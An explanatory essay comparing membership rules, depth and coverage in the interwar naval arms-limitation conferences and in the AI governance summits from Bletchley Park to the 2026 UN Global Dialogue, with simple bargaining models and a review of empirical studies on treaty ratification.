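# Inclusive and exclusive membership in the interwar naval conferences and in AI governance forums

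## Which forums are being compared, and what does membership mean?

Between 1921 and 1936 the leading naval powers held four conferences to limit the size of their fleets. The United States called the first, at Washington, to stop an arms race that had continued after the First World War. The Americans and the Japanese were still carrying out large wartime building programmes, and Britain had to try to match them. The cost strained all three budgets, and the public, most of all in the United States, wanted disarmament. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) describes the resulting treaty as the first to put practical limits on the great powers' capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers and other smaller warships, and the powers tried to set such a limit at Geneva in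 1927 and London in 1930. At a second London conference, in 1935–36, they sought a replacement for the earlier treaties before those expired.

The forums on artificial intelligence (AI) date from 2023 onwards and have looser purposes. The United Kingdom convened a summit at Bletchley Park that November to settle the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused instead on the price of computing power, poor internet connections and the shortage of trained workers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A third kind of forum, of which the annual Global Dialogue of the United Nations (UN)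 is the largest, exists mainly for governments to talk and compare practice. Comparisons between the two periods are rough because the AI forums have no equivalent of battleship tonnage, a single quantity that every delegation could measure.

| Date | Forum | Host | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1921 – Feb 1922 | Washington Conference | United States | 9 states |
| Jun – Aug 1927 | Geneva Naval Conference | United States (convener) | 3 states |
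| Jan – Apr 1930 | London Naval Conference | United Kingdom | 5 states |
| Dec 1935 – Mar 1936 | Second London Naval Conference | United Kingdom | 5 states |
| From May 2023 | Hiroshima AI Process | Japan, as president of the G7 | 7 states and the EU |
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 28 states and the EU |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | 10 states and the EU (leaders' session) |
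| Feb 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France | 58 signatories |
| Feb 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | 86 states and 2 international organisations (endorsements) |
| Jul 2026 | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | United Nations | 163 states |
| Nov 2026 | Meeting on the Paris Declaration | France | about 50 people, among them the leaders of 9 states |

The naval rows count the British Empire as one state. The figures in the last column do not all count the same thing, which is also why published figures for a single event often disagree. For New Delhi, the press gave both 86 and 88. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the text, which accounts for both figures.

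Sources disagree even more about how many states took part in the UN Dialogue. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, reports participants from nearly 170 states. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 member states sat at the same table. But 193 is the number of states entitled to attend, and about thirty of them sent no delegation.

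### Five lists

The word "member" can refer to those on any of five lists. The *invitation list* contains the states, companies or other bodies that a host asks to take part. *Attendees* are those who come. They may not all negotiate every agenda item, so each item has its own, often shorter, list of *negotiators*. A *signatory* signs the finished text. A *party* is a signatory, or a later joiner, whom the text legally binds. For a treaty, this usually requires ratification, the step by which a state confirms its signature under its own constitution. A non-binding declaration creates political expectations but no legal duty, so it can have signatories but no parties.

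The Washington Conference had nine, five, four or three members, depending on the document and sometimes on the article. Nine states attended: the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy, China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal. The agenda covered warships and the position of China, where the other eight states held privileges. On the naval side, according to 1914-1918-online, the United States, Britain and Japan played the decisive roles. Five states signed the naval treaty, because Britain did not want to be the only European power under such limits and so France and Italy had to be included. Four of those five, the ones with islands in the Pacific, signed a separate treaty to respect each other's possessions. One article of the naval treaty restricted only three of its signatories, banning new fortifications on certain Pacific islands of the United States, Britain and Japan.

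In the naval period, too, not every invited state took part. In 1927 the United States invited the other four signatories of the Washington naval treaty to a conference in Geneva, but France and Italy declined.

More participants attended the Bletchley Park summit than joined its declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, updated on the eve of the meeting, lists as confirmed attendees 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and other industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and 7 multilateral ones. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), also published by the UK government, lists only governments and the European Union (EU). The two lists of governments differ slightly. New Zealand is among the confirmed attendees but not among the countries represented in the declaration, which it joined only in October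 2024, while Chile is represented in the declaration but is not listed as a confirmed attendee.

On the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing new models for dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, counting Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind separately. The list omits China, which had joined the declaration the day before, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, both confirmed attendees of the summit. Bletchley is therefore evidence that China and the United States can work together on a declaration about AI safety, but not that they can work together on testing. The declaration has no parties because it is not a treaty.

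Lists of signatories also change after the event, sometimes within hours. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives it in full, and other governments call it the Paris Declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI, and no civil society bodies. The wording also differs slightly,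 as the Canadian version omits verification, which the French and Dutch versions include among the matters on which the signatories want immediate results.

Some of those who attended the Paris meeting did not sign. *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, lists as attendees the leaders of eight countries besides France, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). All eight countries are on the Dutch list, but the United States is not. Macron nevertheless wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from "tous" (everyone), in a post that appears in Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. A host has an interest in letting the list of attendees pass for the list of signatories, so readers should check which one a press release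 gives.

### Inclusive and exclusive membership

*Inclusive membership* is a rule that admits all states, or all who wish to join. *Exclusive membership* is a rule that admits only those who meet a test, such as owning the regulated technology or being an ally of the host. Both terms describe the admission rule, regardless of turnout. The UN Dialogue would still be inclusive if only forty states had come, because every member state could have attended.

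A forum can be open to all states but restrict who else may attend. CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy, reports in its notice *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* that the Geneva meeting was open to all UN member states and observers, intergovernmental organisations with observer status, and UN agencies. Companies, universities and campaign groups needed accreditation, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. By contrast, EJIL: Talk! describes the G7, the G20, the OECD and the World Economic Forum as "comparatively exclusive forums". Membership criteria vary considerably within that group. The G7 has a fixed membership of seven rich democracies, whereas the G20 includes China, India and Brazil.

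A forum can also have different rules for who negotiates a text and who may sign it. In Paris in 2026 the host chose whom to invite, then left the declaration open for others to sign. Treaties do the same with an *accession clause*, which lets states join after the negotiation is over. This makes a forum more open, but only to a degree, since states that join later normally accept wording that others have settled. A forum can therefore be exclusive during the negotiation and inclusive afterwards, and its critics and defenders may each be describing only one of these stages.

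### Depth, coverage and legitimacy

*Depth* is how much a text requires its signatories to do that they would not have done anyway. Even a strict-looking limit may have no depth if the signatories would have stayed within it without the treaty. Suppose a treaty caps each fleet at 500,000 tons. A navy that has 400,000 tons and wants no more gives up nothing by signing, while one that was building towards 700,000 gives up 200,000.

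Nobody can observe what members would have done without an agreement, so every judgement of depth contains a guess. The three main powers at Washington were in a race that all of them had financial reasons to leave, and they might have shown some of the same restraint without a treaty. The depth of AI commitments is often hard to judge because of their wording. In the Dutch government's version of the Paris Declaration, developers undertake to support independent evaluation of their models where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with outside evaluators could agree to this without changing anything. Depth is also separate from legal force, since a binding treaty may commit its members to very little and a declaration without legal force may contain demanding commitments, although its signatories can abandon them more easily.

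*Coverage* is the share of the regulated capability that the signatories hold. That capability is battleships in the naval treaties and frontier models in a text on AI safety. Coverage can be high even when very few states sign. 1914-1918-online calls the United States, Britain and Japan the only major naval powers after the First World War. A treaty among those three and two other states covered all but a few of the world's battleships, though it left out nearly every state.

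AI computing power is similarly concentrated today. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15%. An agreement between those two states would therefore cover about 90% of that computing power, while one among the other 191 UN members would cover at most about 10%. Computing power is only a proxy for the ability to build frontier models, and the estimate excludes supercomputers outside the top 500, but the gap is so wide that a better measure is unlikely to reverse it.

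The naval conferences dealt with battleships that governments owned, but companies own most of the frontier AI models. The coverage of the Paris Declaration therefore depends on whether one counts governments or companies. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the governments that did sign have only a small part of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, so the declaration covers a large part of the American frontier when measured by companies, although Stanciuc notes that Google and Meta are conspicuously absent. The two counts cannot be added together because a company can promise to change how it trains its own models, while a government can require every company in its territory to do so.

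Coverage is easy to confuse with other kinds of breadth. After Bletchley, the British government told Parliament that the 28 signatory governments represented the world leaders in AI development and "a majority of the world’s population and economy". Only the first claim concerns coverage. Population matters for a different reason, and a forum could represent most of the world's people but hardly any of its frontier models. The measure also depends on what a text is for. Much of the New Delhi declaration is about access to computing power, and on that subject the states that lack it are as relevant as those that own it.

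When an agreement leaves some states out, its signatories have to worry about what those states do. One device the naval treaties used was the *escalator clause*, which lets a party exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatens it. The clause makes it safer to sign when others haven't, but it also means that an outsider's buildup can release signatories from their limits.

*Legitimacy* can mean either that governments and citizens accept that a rule-maker has the right to make rules, or that they have good reason to accept this. A rule-maker may be legitimate in one sense but not the other.

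Claims about a forum's legitimacy often concern the people who have to live with the technology, rather than the owners who matter for coverage. China had no great fleet in 1921, but the conference was going to settle matters on Chinese soil, and 1914-1918-online treats China's participation as necessary because one main purpose was a first step towards equal status for the country. Eight other powers would have found it much harder to defend a promise about China to the Chinese if no Chinese delegate had been present. People call for wide membership in AI forums for the same reason. The Paris Declaration describes the risks and opportunities of frontier models as "inherently global", so the citizens of almost every country have a stake in rules that very few countries helped write.

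The central question is whether wide membership makes a forum more legitimate but weakens its terms. If it does, depth should tend to fall and acceptance of the results should tend to rise as membership grows from the three powers at Geneva in 1927 to the 163 delegations in the same city in 2026. The comparison has to allow for the subject, because a large forum may have weak terms only because it took up a softer topic. A small group that agreed on almost nothing would be evidence against a trade-off, as would a large group whose members accepted a real burden.

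## Why might more members mean weaker terms?

The case for small groups rests on a short argument about consent:

1. No authority stands above states, so an agreement binds only those that consent to it.
2. Each state has a limit to the depth it will accept.
3. All members take on the same obligation.
4. The more states a host invites, the likelier it is that one of them has a very low limit.

If all of this is true, the least willing member determines how strong the terms are for everyone, and the terms weaken as membership grows. Political scientists call this the trade-off between depth and participation.

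People who argue that more members mean weaker terms often cite a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes a 1996 account of the plan by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. They wrote that the governments reached consensus by "eliminating any meaningful restrictions on dumping" and provided no means of enforcing the few targets that remained. Pollution went up. The case is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because a smaller group of Mediterranean states might have agreed to terms that were just as weak.

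### The least willing member

A simple calculation shows how fast depth could fall as membership grows. Suppose depth runs from 0, where members change nothing, to 1, the deepest terms any state would consider. Suppose also that each of *n* states has a maximum acceptable depth, drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

A text of depth *t* wins everyone's consent only if all *n* maximums are above *t*. The probability of that is 1 − *t* for one state and (1 − *t*)ⁿ for all of them. Adding up this probability over every *t* from 0 to 1 gives the expected value of the lowest maximum:

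∫₀¹ (1 − *t*)ⁿ d*t* = 1/(*n* + 1)

This result also follows without calculus. If *n* points fall at random on a line, they cut it into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the lowest point lies one gap above zero.

| States that must consent | A forum of that size | Expected depth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Geneva, 1927 | 0.25 |
| 5 | London, 1930 | 0.17 |
| 9 | Washington, 1921–22 | 0.10 |
| 28 | Bletchley Park, 2023 | 0.03 |
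| 163 | UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | 0.006 |

The forums only illustrate group sizes, and the depths are not estimates of what the forums agreed. Most of the loss in depth comes while the group is small. Going from three states to nine lowers depth by 0.15, while going from 28 to 163 lowers it by less than 0.03. On this model, a host who already has 28 governments attending would therefore lose almost no depth by inviting the rest.

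The calculation's least realistic assumption is that hosts invite states at random. Suppose a host knows the limits of all 28 states and invites the five most willing. The expected lowest limit among those five is 24/29, or 0.83, against 0.17 for five states picked at random. Most of the depth of such a group's agreement would come from the host's choice of members rather than from their number. So when a small group agrees on strong terms, that doesn't mean any small group would have done so.

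However, hosts often invite states for reasons other than their willingness to accept limits. The host of an arms conference needs the states with the most arms, and those states have the most to give up. A group chosen to cover the most arms could therefore be less willing to accept limits than a group chosen at random.

The calculation also assumes that states differ as widely as possible. If every state's limit lay between 0.5 and 0.7, a group of 28 could still expect a depth slightly above 0.5. Adding members weakens the terms only when it makes the group more varied, and 28 like-minded governments may find it easier to agree than three rivals.

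The terms a state will accept can also depend on who else signs. At Washington, this was true of Britain, which did not want to be the only European power under naval limits. An extra member can therefore make the existing members willing to go further, which the formula rules out. A reluctant state also has a veto only if the others insist on including it. They can sign without it, though the agreement then covers fewer states.

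### Free-riding and easy compliance

Even a state that likes an agreement may prefer to stay outside it and enjoy the results. In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem using the idea of a self-enforcing agreement, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that restrains itself loses 10, and each of the ten, itself included, gains 4. No state will restrain itself alone, because it would lose 10 and gain only 4. If three states act together, each gains 12 and loses 10, so three have a reason to agree. A fourth state already gains 12 from their restraint and loses nothing. Joining would raise its gain to 16 but make it lose 10, so it stays out. None of the three members leaves, because the other two would then each lose 10 and gain only 8, and would give up restraint as well. The agreement therefore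 stops at three members, each with a net gain of 2, although each of the ten states would have a net gain of 30 if all of them showed restraint.

Milder terms can bring every state into a treaty. Suppose a state loses 1 by taking a smaller step and each state gains 2 from it. All ten states would take that step even without a treaty, because each gains more from its own step than it loses. A treaty requiring it would therefore have ten members but no depth.

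*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on environmental treaties, reports that in the classic models of this kind, large membership also goes with targets well below what would be best for everyone. Later models give more hopeful results by letting members pay others to join, restrict trade with states that don't, or agree that the treaty takes effect only once a minimum number of states has ratified it. In the example above, a rule that nothing happens until all ten have joined would leave each state to choose between 30 and nothing. But it would be hard to make others believe the rule, because three states could gain by going ahead alone and would be tempted to do so.

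A good record of compliance may also reflect weak terms. In their 2010 working paper *Is There a ‘Depth versus Participation’ Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues summarise a warning that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave in 1996. Deep cooperation usually needs strong enforcement because members have more to gain by cheating, so if states comply with a treaty that lacks strong enforcement, the most likely reason is that it required little of them. Downs and his co-authors were answering the "managerial" school, whose members attributed high compliance to negotiation and to help for states in difficulty.

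The warning is sound, but it doesn't show that every well-kept treaty is shallow. States might also keep to demanding terms because each expects the others to stop complying if it cheats. A 95% compliance rate is consistent with both explanations.

### Depth and coverage together

Whether strong terms for a few states are worth more than weak terms for all depends on the depth of the terms and the share of the relevant capability they cover. A rough way to compare the two deals is to multiply depth by coverage. Suppose states with 80% of some capability will accept a depth of 0.6, but a text acceptable to everyone would have a depth of only 0.2. The narrow deal scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the wide one scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.20. On these numbers, the host should keep the group small.

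The ranking can change if the outsiders build up their own capability. The two deals score the same when the insiders hold a third of the total, and below that the narrow deal falls behind. At 30%, for example, it scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the insiders' capability stays constant, the outsiders' must grow eightfold, or double three times, to bring the two deals level. That might take decades for a fleet of battleships, but three years for a technology whose capacity doubles every year.

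Multiplication gives equal value to every unit of restraint, which is often wrong. A deal that covers 80% of the world's fleets may bring roughly 80% of the possible savings on ships. But 80% coverage may achieve far less if the aim is to prevent an accident that any single developer could cause. The measure also leaves out the possibility that insiders' restraint encourages outsiders to build.

A third deal, in which the states with 80% of the capability accept 0.6 and the rest accept 0.2, scores higher than either of the others. It scores 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52 at the start, and 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32 after the outsiders have grown. Nobody has to accept more than before, and the only change is that members no longer have identical obligations.

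### Different obligations for different members

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off disappears without the assumption that all members take on identical obligations. He imagines three states around a shared body of water, two of which are keen to clean it up. If all three had to accept the same limit on pollution, the two keen states would have to agree to a looser one to bring in the third. But the third state wants only to keep polluting, not to have its neighbours pollute more. A treaty that sets strict limits for the two and a loose one for the third, still below its present level of pollution, leaves all three better off.

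Gilligan turns this into a formal model. Each state chooses a level of some harmful activity. It prefers a particular level for itself and zero for every other state, and its losses grow with the square of the distance between actual and preferred levels. A randomly chosen state proposes a list of members and a separate limit for each. The treaty takes effect if every invited state accepts; otherwise, bargaining goes to another round. Members punish cheating by returning to their pre-treaty levels for a set period.

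In his numerical example, four of the five states have an ideal level of 1 for themselves, and the fifth, the reluctant one, has an ideal level of 2.

| Level of the harmful activity | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the three other keen states | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
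| World total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

Admitting the reluctant state tightens the limits on three of the other members. They benefit considerably when that state cuts from 2 to 1.34, so the proposer can demand more from them in return before they would refuse. The proposer keeps a little of the gain for itself by slightly relaxing its own limit, but the world total is still more than a third lower than under the exclusive treaty.

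Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in the model. The reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could keep its level of 2 and benefit from the other four states' restraint. It joins only because, in the model, one refusal can hold up the entire treaty. Real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state, so a state can decline to join and still benefit. Gilligan has therefore answered the argument about consent but not Barrett's argument about free-riding.

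His conclusion also depends on whether the subject allows terms to differ between members. A monetary union has to have one money supply, and Gilligan notes that Europeans argued about whether a "hard core" of states should go ahead without the others. Members of the European Community likewise had to adopt a common external tariff, which obliged some of them to raise their duties. Limits on pollution can differ from state to state, as they did under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and so could limits on fleets, for which the naval treaties set ratios. A cap on computing power for AI could vary in the same way, but a shared standard for testing models would be much less useful if each member had its own.

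Gilligan also finds little sign that the hosts of some large agreements tried to keep reluctant states out at the start. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) started in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies at the time. India, then one of the most protectionist states in the world, was an early member. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals concerned. Because a small share of the world's states covered so much of that consumption, the Protocol is better evidence that a treaty can do without most states than that it gains by having them all.

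Tailoring obligations to each state makes negotiation harder. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering all states the same agreement is wasteful, because the terms ignore differences in their compliance costs. Separate agreements between pairs of states fit better but require many more negotiations. Five states form 10 pairs, and 28 states form 378. A single treaty with a schedule of different limits avoids most of that work, but the members still have to agree on who gets which limit, and every state has a reason to present itself as reluctant.

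### Starting small and admitting others later

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed another solution to the problem in 1998. They claimed that large agreements end up deeper if they start with few members than if they start with many. Gilligan sets out their model to criticise it. Eleven states are ranked from most to least committed, and the members vote on one policy for all. Under simple majority voting, the median member's preference becomes the policy. (The original model requires a two-thirds majority, which doesn't change the point.) The policy is therefore the sixth state's preference if all eleven join, but the third state's if only the five most committed do. The founders then admit each of the other states once it is willing to accept the stricter policy.

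Suppose the eleven states have preferred depths of 1.0, 0.9 and so on down to 0, and that each state's preferred depth is the most it would accept. Under a rule of consent, all eleven would agree on a depth of 0, and the first five alone would agree on 0.6. Under majority voting, the depths would be 0.5 and 0.8. Majority voting reduces the trade-off between membership and depth but does not remove it, and it works only if the outvoted states stay. They can refuse to sign an international agreement, which is Gilligan's main reason for preferring a bargaining model.

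Starting small also achieves less until others join. If the eleven states have equal shares of the capability, the group of five scores 0.8 × 5/11 = 0.36 on depth times coverage, while the full group under majority voting scores 0.5. The small group scores higher only after two more states have joined on the original terms, so the case for starting small depends on outsiders joining later. Gilligan also points out that the two most committed founders could do less than they were already doing and still comply with a policy set by the third.

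The European Community, which Gilligan himself cites, began with six states and grew both wider and deeper. Two other works support the idea that sequence matters, though neither settles it. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states conclude shallower trade agreements the first time because their preferences differ more, but they expect no such effect in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which membership can grow large even if it starts small. It also adds duration to the trade-off, contrasting narrow, deep, long-lived agreements with broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

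### What tests on real treaties have found

Bernauer and colleagues made one of the largest attempts to test the trade-off. Their article covers 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every state. For each treaty, they counted the ratifications up to 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They also recorded which of these features each text contained: numerical obligations, monitoring, enforcement, a dispute settlement procedure, financial or technical assistance, and a secretariat. They then used regression (a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors) to estimate how the number of ratifications varied with each feature. They accounted for how long the treaty had been open, its subject, and whether it dealt with a global or domestic problem.

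The 2010 working paper used almost the same data and reached a different result on the feature that matters most here.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications, 2010 version | Change in ratifications, 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Specific obligations | −13% | −30%* |
| Monitoring | +9% | +6% |
| Enforcement | +1% | +6% |
| Assistance to all members | +81%* | +79%* |
| Assistance to developing countries only | +446%* | +648%* |
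| Its own secretariat | −47%* | −34%* |

An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect this large less than one time in twenty. In their working paper, Bernauer and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of specific obligations from zero. In the published version, they report that such obligations cut ratifications by about 30%. The earlier model included voting rules and regular meetings, and split dispute settlement into three types. The later model drops the first two and combines the three types into one category, which is associated with 29% more ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues report that the main results hold when they add several of the dropped variables back, so the change of controls may not fully explain why the two versions differ.

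The two results conflict less than they seem to. Their standard errors imply rough 95% ranges of −37% to +23% for the working paper and −49% to −4% for the article. Both ranges are compatible with a moderate deterrent effect, but they are too wide to estimate its size with confidence.

The measure of depth is also crude. It records only whether a treaty has numerical targets, as three-quarters of those in the working paper's data do, so a trivial target counts the same as a demanding one. The Kyoto Protocol counts as having specific obligations and had 109 ratifications by 2006, but its targets applied only to a listed group of countries, and many of the countries that ratified it had none. Bernauer and colleagues concede that monitoring and enforcement clauses may be little more than nominal, in which case states would have no reason to avoid them. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study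 of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, separates depth on paper from depth in practice, which it estimates from how much joint membership increases trade between two countries. This estimate is closer to real depth than a count of clauses is.

More seriously, the test measures how many states ratify finished treaties, but the consent argument is about how the number of states negotiating a treaty affects its text. If negotiators have already weakened a treaty to satisfy the least willing member, its ratification record will not show that. Bernauer and colleagues admit that a dilemma may well exist at the bargaining stage and that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter states. They reply that the number of ratifications would vary less if all treaties were lowest common denominators, but this rules out only the extreme case in which all of them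 are.

The large figures for assistance need similar caution. Only about one treaty in nine offers help specifically to developing countries, and these include the UN conventions on climate, desertification and the law of the sea. Governments designed those three for nearly universal membership, so the assistance may not be why countries joined. Even so, the effect is strongest among the poorest countries, as one would expect if assistance encourages countries to join. This pattern also fits Barrett's theory, in which payments can lead states to join an agreement they would otherwise leave to others.

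Other studies have had mixed results. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study of 55 agreements by Leinaweaver (2012), which found that agreements with precise targets had more ratifications, perhaps because the targets made the commitments more credible. Spilker and Koubi (2016), using data on about 220 treaties and 162 countries, found that stricter agreements deterred states. Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer report in *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the deterrents in that study included monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement, which had seemed harmless or helpful in 2013. Their own study of 154 countries and 178 treaties found that states were more likely to ratify treaties that let non-governmental organisations into members' meetings. Bellelli and colleagues conclude from the whole literature that stringency does encourage free-riding, but that some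 features can strengthen a treaty without driving states away.

None of these tests covers arms control. Bernauer and colleagues cite earlier studies, on security as well as trade, human rights and the environment, in which states were less likely to ratify treaties that would require them to change their behaviour. That supports the premise that states have limits on what they will accept, but it does not show how the number of negotiators affects the terms of a security treaty. The method would also work poorly for battleships or frontier AI models, because it counts every state's ratification equally and so ignores coverage.

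## Who was invited to the naval conferences, and on what principle?

The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, which summarises the documents in the first volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States* for 1921, shows almost day by day how the United States chose whom to invite to the first naval conference. On 8 July 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, cabled London, Paris, Rome and Tokyo to ask whether each government would accept an invitation to a conference on limiting armaments.

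Senator William Borah had called for a conference of three powers, as Wilson and McBride recount in *Washington Disarmament Conference* (2023), and on 12 July a naval spending act authorised President Warren Harding to invite Britain and Japan. By then Harding's government had also approached France and Italy. It called these four countries and the United States the Principal Allied and Associated Powers, the name for the main victors in the First World War.

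France may have been invited because of its army, which was one of the largest in Europe. The formal invitation covered armaments in general, with naval armaments first. Britain's reluctance to be the only European power under naval limits was probably not the reason, since Hughes cabled all four capitals on the same day, before Britain had replied.

### How the Far East joined the agenda

On the day Hughes sent his inquiries, the American ambassador in London, George Harvey, reported a British proposal for a conference on the Pacific and the Far East. The British suggested that Harding widen his own conference to include those questions, and they wanted a quick answer. Willoughby (1922) explains in *China at the Conference* that the prime minister, David Lloyd George, hoped to reply on 11 July to a member of the House of Commons who had asked him on 7 July about inviting the United States,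 Japan and China to a conference on the Far East. Lloyd George was also discussing the future of the Anglo-Japanese alliance with the dominion prime ministers, who were then in London.

On 8 July Hughes sent inquiries that concerned only armaments. On 9 July he agreed to the British recommendations and proposed inviting China as well. On 10 July he raised the Far East with France, Italy, Japan and China, and the State Department announced both subjects. Wilson and McBride therefore have the order wrong when they write that Hughes accepted the British recommendations before sending his inquiries.

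Britain and the United States still had different ideas of how the talks would work. Lloyd George told the Commons that Harding had suggested "a preliminary meeting" on the Pacific, and his government offered to hold it in London. Hughes refused. On 19 July Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, tried a more modest version, as Harvey reported in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State*. Curzon wanted quiet talks in London among the United States, China, Japan and the British Empire on four matters:

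- equal access to trade with China
- China's territorial integrity
- the Chinese province of Shantung, where Japan had seized German holdings in 1914
- leased territory in and around the Pacific

A week later the British proposed meeting the Americans and the Japanese at Bar Harbor, Maine, to prepare an agenda, this time without China. Hughes objected that it would be a preliminary conference in all but name, and by 2 August Britain had given up the idea. If Hughes had agreed, three great powers could have settled the agenda on China before any Chinese delegate arrived.

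Japan welcomed the arms conference but hesitated to discuss the Far East there. When it accepted in late July, it asked the Americans to keep "accomplished facts" and problems that concerned only particular powers off the agenda. Its position in Shantung could be described as either. Hughes, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, had a much wider agenda in mind, including the integrity of China and Russia, Germany's former Pacific possessions, cables and the drug trade. The length of the agenda affected the guest list because each new subject gave another state a reason to ask for a seat.

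### One conference with two lists

The formal invitations to Britain, France, Italy and Japan are dated 11 August. In the text released by the White House (1921), Harding argued that the arms race would continue unless "the powers most largely concerned" agreed to stop it. China's invitation has the same date and similar wording, but Willoughby notes that it lacks the paragraph on armaments. China was invited to take part only in the discussion of Pacific and Far Eastern questions.

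Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal had to wait. The State Department's summaries give these dates for 1921:

| Government | First contact in the summaries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Italy, Japan | 8 July: inquiry from Hughes | 11 August: invitation to discuss both subjects |
| China (Peking) | 10 July: inquiry from Hughes | 11 August: invitation to discuss the Far East |
| Belgium | 13 July: request for an invitation | 4 October: invitation to discuss the Far East |
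| Netherlands | 9 August: report of its wish to attend | 4 October: invitation to discuss the Far East |
| Portugal | 22 September: talk with Hughes | 4 October: invitation to discuss the Far East |
| Spain | 16 July: request for an invitation | Refusal |
| China (Canton) | 22 July: request for a seat | No separate invitation |
| Soviet Russia | 19 July: protest | No invitation |
| Far Eastern Republic | 17 September: American announcement on its request | Refusal |

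A contemporary report, the Waikato Times' *Washington Conference* (1921), confirms that Hughes was sending the invitations to Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal on 4 October. Wilson and McBride date all eight invitations to 11 August, which is almost eight weeks too early for these three.

The delay came partly from the way Hughes admitted new members. On 3 September he asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would consent to Belgium and the Netherlands taking part, and on 27 September he asked them the same about Portugal. He did not ask China, although it had already accepted an invitation to the same talks, so China, unlike the great powers, had no opportunity to object to new members of the Far Eastern group.

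The usual count of nine powers includes the host, so Hughes needed to send only eight invitations. Sir John Salmond, who represented New Zealand, lists all nine, starting with the United States, in an official report now in the National Library of New Zealand (1922). 1914-1918-online mentions nine nations but lists only eight, omitting the United States.

In another passage of the National Library of New Zealand copy, Salmond explains why only these nine attended. Only the five great powers worked on naval limits. The other four came because they had "territorial interests in the Pacific". This fits the Netherlands, which ruled the East Indies, and Portugal, which held Macau and part of Timor, but it fits Belgium poorly because it had no Pacific colony. *The Washington Conference*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, attributes Belgium's claim to its railway interests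 in the Far East.

More accurately, the second list consisted of China and states with privileges there. This does not fully explain the list, because Denmark, Sweden and Spain also had treaty privileges in China but did not attend. Belgium and the Netherlands had lobbied for seats, and the great powers had agreed to admit them.

Countries on the second list had the same standing as the great powers on Far Eastern questions. Willoughby emphasises that no proposal could become a treaty without the consent of every power concerned. The size of a delegation therefore mattered little. The Netherlands sent five delegates and the United States four, but each government could withhold its consent.

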